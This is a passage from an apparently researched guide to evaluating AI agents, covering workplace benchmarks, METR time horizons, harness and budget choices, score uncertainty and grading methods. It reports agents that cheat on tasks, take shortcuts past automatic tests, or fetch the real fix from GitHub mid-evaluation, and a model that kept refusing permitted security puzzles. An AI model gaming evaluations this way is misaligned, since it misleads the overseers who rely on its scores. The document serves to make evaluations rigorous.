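| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% | about $570 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% | about $2,400 |
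| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 34.3% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 20.4% | about $90 |

The Near-Term tier suits teams that want a cheap test for frequent use. Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam contains the tasks that nearly every agent failed. The best result on Last-Exam was 2.6%, or one task out of 38, so it can't rank the agents of June 2026, but it leaves room to measure later ones. The three agents' overall scores differ by only five or six tasks, while their costs differ by a factor of more than 25.

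Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the job or chosen the wrong approach. It often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialist software. An exam might reveal gaps in the model's knowledge of the field, but it would not reveal that the model chooses the wrong tool.

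### Price, coverage and the missing client

| Test | Where the work comes from | What counts as success | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | Experts prefer it to a professional's product, or call it a tie | Reports, spreadsheets and slides |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly paid freelance jobs | A reasonable client would accept it | Design, media and other project work |
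| AA-Briefcase | Scenarios that industry experts built | Rubric and judges' comparisons | Analysis that draws on many files |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science | Technical problems and research practice | Every automatic test passes | Well-defined technical work |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Open-source projects | A maintainer would merge it | Changes to existing software |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' finished projects | Mostly programs that compare it with a reference | Professions that other tests leave out |

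These tests take a lot of expert time to build. Experts spent more than 40 hours per task building FrontierCode 2.0's 132 tasks, or over 5,280 hours in total, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. LLM judges cost less than human graders, but one that the Center for AI Safety built passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did.

High costs keep the tests small. On a test of 240 projects, a score of 41% has a standard error of about three percentage points. GDPval's public set has only five tasks per occupation, so one task can move an occupation's score by up to 20 points. The score for nurses is therefore too imprecise for a hospital to rely on when judging how well a model does nurses' paperwork.

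Existing benchmarks still leave out many kinds of work. Sun and colleagues used a language model to match other benchmarks to their 55 fields and found that GDPval covers 16 and the RLI 14. Together, the 16 major benchmarks they examined left 13 fields uncovered. Their own public set covers every field, but some have only one task.

None of these tests has a live client. A real freelancer can ask which of two measurements is right, show a draft and correct it after a complaint. An agent that has to guess may do worse on the test than it would in practice. But the test makers removed projects with missing files or unclear instructions, which makes the test easier than many real jobs. An employer should therefore check separately whether an agent asks sensible questions and adapts when a client changes their mind.

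A company with enough records can also build a test from its own work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test that Snowflake, a data company, made from 65 code changes its engineers had already reviewed and merged. Snowflake wanted its own test because its main code base has 63,000 source files, not counting tests, while the projects in SWE-bench have about 3,000 each. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so that measure leaves little room to show improvement. The test is still useful for finding weak spots, since agents succeeded in 80% of attempts when a change involved only Java but in 55% when it also involved C++. Snowflake's managers can use that figure to decide which changes need closer review. But the test relies on the automatic tests that came with each change, so it would not catch a shortcut like the one in the warning messages.

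## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Each test so far scores agents on its own set of tasks, so the scores share no unit, and none shows how many hours of human work an agent could take over. METR's time horizon measures agents in hours of human work. The 50% horizon is the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is the strongest candidate for a single number about agents because it puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale and a manager can understand it without seeing the tasks. But it is easy to misread, and it has become less precise as agents have improved.

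### From human times to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR contracts skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
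2. METR puts the model in a harness, adjusts the set-up on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the same S shape as those in item response theory, but human time takes the place of an estimated difficulty. If a person needs time t for a task, the agent's chance of success is

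P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is how many logits the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose β is 0.7, an illustrative value. Each doubling of task length then roughly halves the odds of success, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has odds of about two to one on a 6-hour task and four to one, or an 80% chance, on a 3-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 3 hours. On the same curve, its 95% horizon is about 40 minutes and its 99% horizon is less than 8 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 1.8 hours, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in how reliably they finish shorter tasks.

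METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

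### Estimates from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the length of task the best models could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes.

METR (2026) revised the suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because the tasks had changed. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Extrapolating one year from a 12-hour estimate gives about 55 hours with the old doubling time and 83 hours with the new one. METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old margins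 of error and thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
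| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026), so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

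The last two intervals are very wide because fixing the position of a curve takes failures as well as successes, and these models failed too few of the long tasks. Mythos Preview has a lower upper limit than Opus 4.6 even though it is the stronger model, which shows that the upper limits carry little information. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it said that the model was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure and added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. David Rein of METR had already warned about the Opus 4.6 estimate: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

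The AI critic Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks are too easy for Mythos only at the 50% standard, and would still be hard for it at 80% or 95%. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is about 16 hours, but its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, well below the length at which METR runs short of tasks. Evaluators can therefore keep using the 80% horizon for a while after the 50% horizon has become unreliable.

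METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

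These figures fit the earlier ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February, about seven months before Astra, and a 12-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 46 hours in seven months. Progress was faster than even close observers expected. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

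### Few long tasks and guessed human times

In 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. With a slope of 0.7, an agent's success rate near its horizon falls by about 17.5 percentage points for each doubling of task length. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon, solving one more of them would raise the success rate by 7 points and lengthen the horizon by about a third. Shorter and longer tasks make the estimate more stable, but a few tasks on a topic a developer happened to train for could still shift the result noticeably.

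The human times for long tasks are also weakly supported. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in the November suite most of the human times are estimates. The reason is probably cost. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, so three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost $540,000, and some of those people would fail. Errors in the estimates carry over into the agent's measured horizon. If experts guess 40 hours for tasks that would take 20, an agent that can do half of them gets a horizon of 40 hours instead of 20.

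Errors of this kind distort the trend more than a constant bias would. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. But METR timed people on most of the short tasks and estimated the times for most of the long ones, so any bias in the estimates affects only the newest models and would look like a speed-up or slowdown in AI progress.

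METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by allowing the increase per doubling to vary. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from finishing 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

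The best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1, which reached a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore reflect the measurement scale more than improvement in the models. The problem is smaller for today's models, since METR's assumption holds reasonably well above 30 minutes. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon estimate, especially as evaluators add longer tasks.

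### Clean tasks and people new to the job

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the task before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who knew the project would need. Counting only successful attempts can shorten the measured times, because people who would have taken longest may give up. A one-week horizon therefore means a week for a skilled person who is new to the project, and the engineer who maintains the software might do the same job in a day.

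Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects that METR timed too few people, that they were too similar to METR's own staff, and that the tasks are unrealistic because an agent never has to work with anyone else and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. METR accepts much of the criticism of its tasks. It calls them "cleaner" than paid work and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, and a separate METR study of whether maintainers would merge agents' code found a similar pattern.

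OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on their own staff's tasks, which give a clearer picture of the gap between benchmarks and the workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, collects these figures and puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

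Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured, because an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, a gap of three to four times remains. But Naam estimated the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR measurements. The estimate relies on a rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon, so an error of five points would change the answer by a factor of two. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, since OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

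METR's newer tasks test one likely cause, that real work often needs judgment no program can check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff found none useful, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to show a trend.

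Horizons outside software may be longer or shorter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth but different horizon lengths in other kinds of work, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Longer tasks are also not always harder for agents, since success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer.

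Critics also ask why METR doesn't report horizons at a success rate closer to what employers require, such as 99%. METR answers that it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Also, if 2% of the tasks had broken checks, even a perfect agent would score 98%, so its 99% horizon could not be measured.

### What a portfolio gains

The time horizon is most useful to forecasters. A percentage score levels off near 100%, but evaluators can extend the horizon by adding longer tasks, if they can afford to time people on them. Safety teams can use it as a rough measure of how much technical work an agent could do without help. Both groups should report the 50% and 80% horizons with their confidence intervals and the version of the task suite. They should also re-run some older models on the new tasks before joining estimates from different versions into one trend line.

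The horizon is much less useful to a buyer. Its margins of error are too wide to separate models released within a few months of each other, and METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026 its list still lacked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The horizon also leaves out price. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 there for each 1% gain in speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so above a few thousand dollars a person was still the better investment.

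A company can apply METR's method to its own work if it has records of how long past jobs took its employees and a reliable way to tell whether the agent's version is acceptable. With a dozen or more jobs in each band of length, it can fit the same curve and estimate an 80% horizon based on its own employees' times. If that horizon is 20 minutes, that is a sensible starting limit for the jobs it gives the agent, even if METR reports a different horizon for the same model.

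## Running the tests: harness, budget and number of attempts

An agent's score depends on its model, harness and budget, and changing the harness or budget can change which model ranks first. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to compare models on equal terms by running nine of them on nine benchmarks in shared harnesses. They made 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data.

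Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard in HAL's harness. When the HAL team ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, it scored 78%. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives figures for four models.

| Model | HAL's harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
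| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 falls from first place to last, and Opus 4.5 rises from third to first. The team is unsure why. Newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or HAL's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### One harness for every model, or the best for each

A common harness allows models to be compared with the same tools, instructions and limits, but a model that suits the harness badly looks weaker than it is. Running each model in its best available harness shows what a customer can get from it, or the most that an attacker could. But the results then also depend on how much work each developer put into its harness and how hard the tester searched for a good one.

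Swapping one modern harness for another often makes little difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated the runs unchanged, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also altered 13%, while swapping the model altered 26%.

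There were exceptions with the harness OpenCode. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it did not ask the model to continue replies that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it led one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and that GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own harness. Liu and Han compared harnesses that developers keep up to date, whereas HAL's CORE-Bench harness dates from 2024. Using an old harness that holds back new models is therefore a bigger risk than choosing the second-best modern one.

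Rankings of models are also less stable than rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same if conditions changed. On HAL's benchmarks, rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone, which are meant to hold in any harness, scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.10 to the model scores, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. An evaluator who wants to make claims about a model itself should add a second harness before adding tasks.

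Choosing the best harness after seeing the test scores inflates the model's score. If seven harnesses are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven harnesses, deals with this by choosing the harness on some tasks and scoring it on others.

Buyers need the harness their company will use, and safety teams need the strongest one they can find. Forecasters need a common harness that they can rerun on old and new models, and they need to check occasionally that it has not fallen behind newer harnesses.

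### Settings to fix and publish

Artificial Analysis publishes the settings it uses for each test in its index. These settings make a useful checklist, although the right values depend on the purpose. Several limits are counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

| Setting | Artificial Analysis's choice |
|---|---|
| Harness and tools | On Terminal-Bench 4.0, mini-swe-agent, which has a single command-line tool; on AA-Briefcase, the company's own harness, Stirrup |
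| Turn limit | 500 on Terminal-Bench 4.0; 1,000 on Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Time limit | The test makers' limit for each task; on Terminal-Bench-Science, also 30 seconds per command |
| Reasoning effort | Stated beside each score, for example "max" |
| Temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are | 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends otherwise |
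| Length of one reply | 16,384 tokens for non-reasoning models; the developer's maximum for reasoning models |
| Context handling | On Terminal-Bench 4.0, no summarising, so the agent always sees the full transcript |
| Internet access | None on AA-Briefcase; web search on GDPval-AA |
| Retries after technical failures | Up to 30, then a manual review |
| Attempts per task | Three on Terminal-Bench 4.0; one on AutomationBench |

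Settings such as internet access can matter more than they appear to. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could go online, and DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Temperature can affect scores as much as the choice of model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one programming model solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, because the software that runs the models introduces small variations.

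Evaluators must also decide how to treat attempts that crash. Artificial Analysis scores them as zero on AutomationBench, while Liu and Han removed attempts lost to faults in the testing equipment. If 5% of attempts crash and the agent solves 60% of the rest, the first rule gives a score of 57% and the second gives 60%.

A larger token budget costs more, but with a small one the score partly reflects how sparingly the agent uses tokens. METR checks whether a budget is large enough by plotting the score at each level of token use, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the agent with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, which suggests that the original budget was adequate.

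Higher reasoning effort lowered Gemini 4 Neon's score on long documents, and it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. They also found that some providers change the model behind the same name without notice, so a published result should include the provider and the date of the run.

### How uncertain a score is

GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, seven points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, when Artificial Analysis ran it three times on each of 66 tasks. The standard error of that score, as an estimate of how Astra would do on other tasks of the same kind, depends on how much its success rate varies between tasks. If Astra solved each task either always or never, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be √(0.591 × 0.409 / 66), or about 6 points. If every task were equally hard for Astra, all 198 attempts would count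 as independent, and the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

The true figure lies in between. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula

standard error = √((B + W/n) / M)

where M is the number of tasks and n the number of attempts at each. B is the variance in the agent's success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the average score.

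Published results sometimes allow an estimate of W. In E-Bench, the test of product settings, Kimi K3 succeeded on one or two of its three attempts at 28.8% of tasks. The expected value of that share is 3W, so W is about 0.096, or half of p(1 − p). If Astra is about as consistent on Terminal-Bench, its standard error there is 4.9 points.

Treating repeated attempts at a task as new tasks makes a score look far more precise than it is. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, this gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

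Astra and Fable attempted the same 66 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting Fable's success rate from Astra's on each task. If these differences have standard deviation s, the standard error of Astra's lead is s/√66. The 7-point lead is at least twice its standard error only if s is below about 0.29. But if half the variance comes from chance between attempts, s would be about 0.28 even for two equally able models, and any real difference in their strengths would raise it. The lead is therefore borderline at best, and the task-by-task results would be needed to tell whether it is larger than chance would explain.

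Pairing still makes much smaller differences detectable. On the 84 tasks of *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, a paired comparison can typically detect a difference of 9.2 points 80% of the time. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 18.3 points, and would need about four times as many tasks to match the paired one.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a paired test detects 80% of the time as 2.80 × s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the per-task score differences and M is the number of tasks. If s is 0.35, detecting a 7-point lead takes about 200 tasks. An evaluator who compares 78 pairs of systems at once will find some large gaps by chance. The strictest correction for this replaces 2.80 with 4.26, which raises the number of tasks needed to about 450.

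A difference that is significant in one run can also lose significance when runs are combined. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 445 programming tasks, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one scored 3.4 points below another, a significant difference for that run alone. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

### More tasks or more repeats

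The formula also shows how to allocate a fixed number of attempts. The table assumes a score of 59% and an agent as consistent as Kimi K3.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 66 | 6.1 points |
| 66 | 3 | 198 | 4.9 points |
| 66 | 10 | 660 | 4.5 points |
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 3.5 points |
| 198 | 3 | 594 | 2.9 points |

With a budget of 198 attempts, adding new tasks reduces error much more than repeating the same ones. Raising attempts from three to ten on the same 66 tasks more than triples the cost but reduces error by only 0.4 points, because repeats don't measure how the agent would do on tasks outside the test.

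*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested code-review feedback on 36 tasks, each run 13 times, which gave 468 paired results for each model. Repeats of the same task gave such similar results that the 468 pairs were only as informative as 38 to 195 independent pairs. The paper concludes that more tasks would have helped, rather than more repeats.

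Repeats are worthwhile when new tasks are unavailable or too expensive to write, and they are the only way to measure pass^k. They also help a developer compare two versions of an agent on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between an agent's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. A developer who runs each version only once will often adopt a change that had no effect. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement four times in five takes about nine runs of each version.

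Artificial Analysis repeats the small Terminal-Bench but runs the much larger AutomationBench only once. This is a sensible pattern for most portfolios. Spreading tasks over several benchmarks also helps if the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, for the same number of tasks, reliability is about 0.44 when they all come from one benchmark and 0.75 when they come from nine.

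### Cost per task

The Artificial Analysis index measures cost as well as score. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on score, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. It reports time per task in the same way, and in June 2026 the leading models took between 1.5 and 13.5 minutes. These times cover only text generation by the model, so a user would also wait for the tools.

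A buyer can combine price and success rate by calculating the expected cost of a task, which is the model's price plus its failure rate times the cost of fixing a failure. Fable costs $4.37 more per task than Astra. If its success rate on a company's tasks were 5 percentage points higher, its expected cost would be lower whenever fixing a failure cost more than about $87. A bank might easily spend that much correcting a wrong payment, but a marketing team might spend less redoing a draft.

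The choice of harness can affect cost far more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, for the same model, tokens per solved task differed up to 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved. Claude Code sends much longer instructions with every step and keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation.

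Prices also change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Evaluators should therefore publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. The counts should separate new input from repeated input, which providers bill at a discount.

### When a filter sends requests to another model

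Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra filters for requests that might help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical harm, or copying the model. When a filter flags a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis used Claude Opus 4.8 as this fallback, which took over on 2% of GDPval-AA tasks, and labels such scores "with fallback" (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

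On a pass-or-fail test of office work, a 2% fallback rate can change the score by at most 2 points. The effect can be much larger on a security test. Suppose the filter sends 60 of 100 tasks to the weaker model, which solves half of them, while the stronger model solves 80% of the other 40. The system scores 62%, which doesn't measure how well either model performs on its own.

An evaluator should report the 62% as the product's score, along with the name of the fallback model and the share of tasks it handled. Without a fallback, a blocked request may count as a failure, so the same model can score differently depending on the configuration.

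A buyer needs the product's score with the filter on, since employees will use it that way. A safety team also needs the strong model's results with the filter off, because someone might steal the model or find a way around the filter. Getting those results usually requires the developer's help.

### Under-elicitation

A test under-elicits a model when the set-up fails to bring out abilities the model has, so the score looks like a limit of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, the full records of attempts, from nine models on 71 security puzzles. One model, labelled B4, never engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly submitted apologies and refusals as answers, and called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The Institute could not say whether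 B4 was able to solve the puzzles it had refused.

Guidelines by METR (2024) separate spurious failures, which a simple fix would remove on almost any task, from real ones, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea. Evaluators fix spurious failures whenever they appear, even during the final test. They try to reduce real failures only on a separate set of practice tasks, because doing so during the final test would tune the agent to that test. Any real failures that remain count in the results. METR called these recommendations informed guesses, because it had not yet tried the full procedure.

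The signs in the table come from METR's guidelines and its later runs with Codex, and from the Institute's review.

| Sign in the transcript | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses, openly or through its answers | Safety training or a filter | Report how often; if the question is what the model can do at most, test a version that does not refuse |
| It asks for approval, or offers further help to a user who isn't there | It assumes someone is reading | State that nobody will reply |
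| It gives up or submits unchecked work with most of its budget left | It does not know its budget | Show the remaining tokens and tell it to check its answer |
| It writes long messages but calls few tools | Unclear instructions, or it has given up | Revise the instructions on practice tasks |
| It uses almost no reasoning tokens at a high setting | The setting may not be working | Check the request that the harness sends |
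| Its instructions break off, a file is missing or the browser crashes | A bug | Fix it and rerun the affected tasks |

Low success on easy tasks is another warning sign, as are very different scores on repeated attempts at the same task. Technical faults are common enough to justify checking for them. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed attempts, though some of those attempts would have failed anyway.

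An evaluator comparing models must check every model's transcripts for faults with equal care and apply each fix to all the models. Repairing the set-up only for a model that scored lower than expected would raise its score and leave the others with their bugs.

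## Grading the results and checking that the scores are real

After the runs, the evaluator grades the agents' replies, changed records and files. A hidden test may reject good work because it demands something the task never mentioned, and a lenient judge may accept bad work because it looks good. Weak tests put 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the wrong position, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

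### Six grading methods

| Method | Where it fits | How bad work passes | How good work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Questions with one short answer | The model guesses or remembers | The model writes the answer in another form |
| Check on the final state | Changes to records | The check ignores the content | A second correct result exists |
| Test suite | Computer code | The tests skip part of the job | The tests demand an unstated detail |
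| Rubric | Reports whose requirements someone can list | The fault is not on the list | The judge misreads a criterion |
| Blind pairwise comparison | Work whose quality no list captures | The rival's work is worse | The rival's work is slightly better |
| Human expert | Work that takes professional judgment or software | The expert misses a hidden fault | The expert prefers another style |

Methods near the top of the table are generally cheaper and easier to repeat, so it makes sense to use the highest one that still checks what matters. Checking the records is enough to grade a refund, but a floor plan needs a human grader.

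Even simple grading methods can give wrong scores. A program that searches the water-bottle agent's messages for "54.04" would also accept "the refund is not $54.04", so Zhu and colleagues advise test makers to allow for negation and for equivalent ways of writing an answer. A test suite can run thousands of inputs and still miss errors if the inputs are too similar. For example, if a function should turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone, a program that always returns zero passes when every test input is negative. KernelBench, which has agents write routines for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct routines by 31 percentage points because its test inputs were not varied enough.

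On AA-Briefcase, as on GDP.pdf, the rubric judge receives the submitted work but not the files it draws on. Artificial Analysis therefore has the judge check only that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so a precise reference to a page that contradicts the submitted work could pass.

In pairwise comparisons, random mistakes by the judge shrink the measured gaps between systems. A system with a 200-point Elo lead should win 76% of the time. If the judge errs in one comparison out of ten, the system wins only 71%, and its measured lead shrinks to about 154 points. Artificial Analysis now fits its AA-Briefcase ratings with a formula that allows for wrong verdicts, using error rates estimated from past judgments.

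### Every criterion or the average

Suppose three agents each write the same four reports, and a judge checks each report against ten criteria. The middle columns show how many criteria each report meets.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Reports that meet every criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 75% |
| Agent B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0% | 90% |
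| Agent C | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25% | 85% |

Agent A ranks first and B last if a report must pass every criterion, but averaging the scores reverses their positions. If an employee will correct every report anyway, B is the best choice, since each of its reports has only one fault. If the reports go straight to clients, none of B's is ready to send. Two of A's are, but the company benefits only if it can identify them.

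The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a flawless answer graded on 13 criteria, a typical number for GDP.pdf, passes only 88% of the time. At 3%, it passes 67% of the time. The highest expected score is then well below 100%, and it falls as test makers add criteria.

One compromise is to separate fatal faults from minor ones, as the blocking criteria in FrontierCode do. Artificial Analysis uses a related rule for Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination (an invented fact that matters). Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the three judges who found every criterion met, so a mistake by one judge removes a third of the credit for the task instead of all of it.

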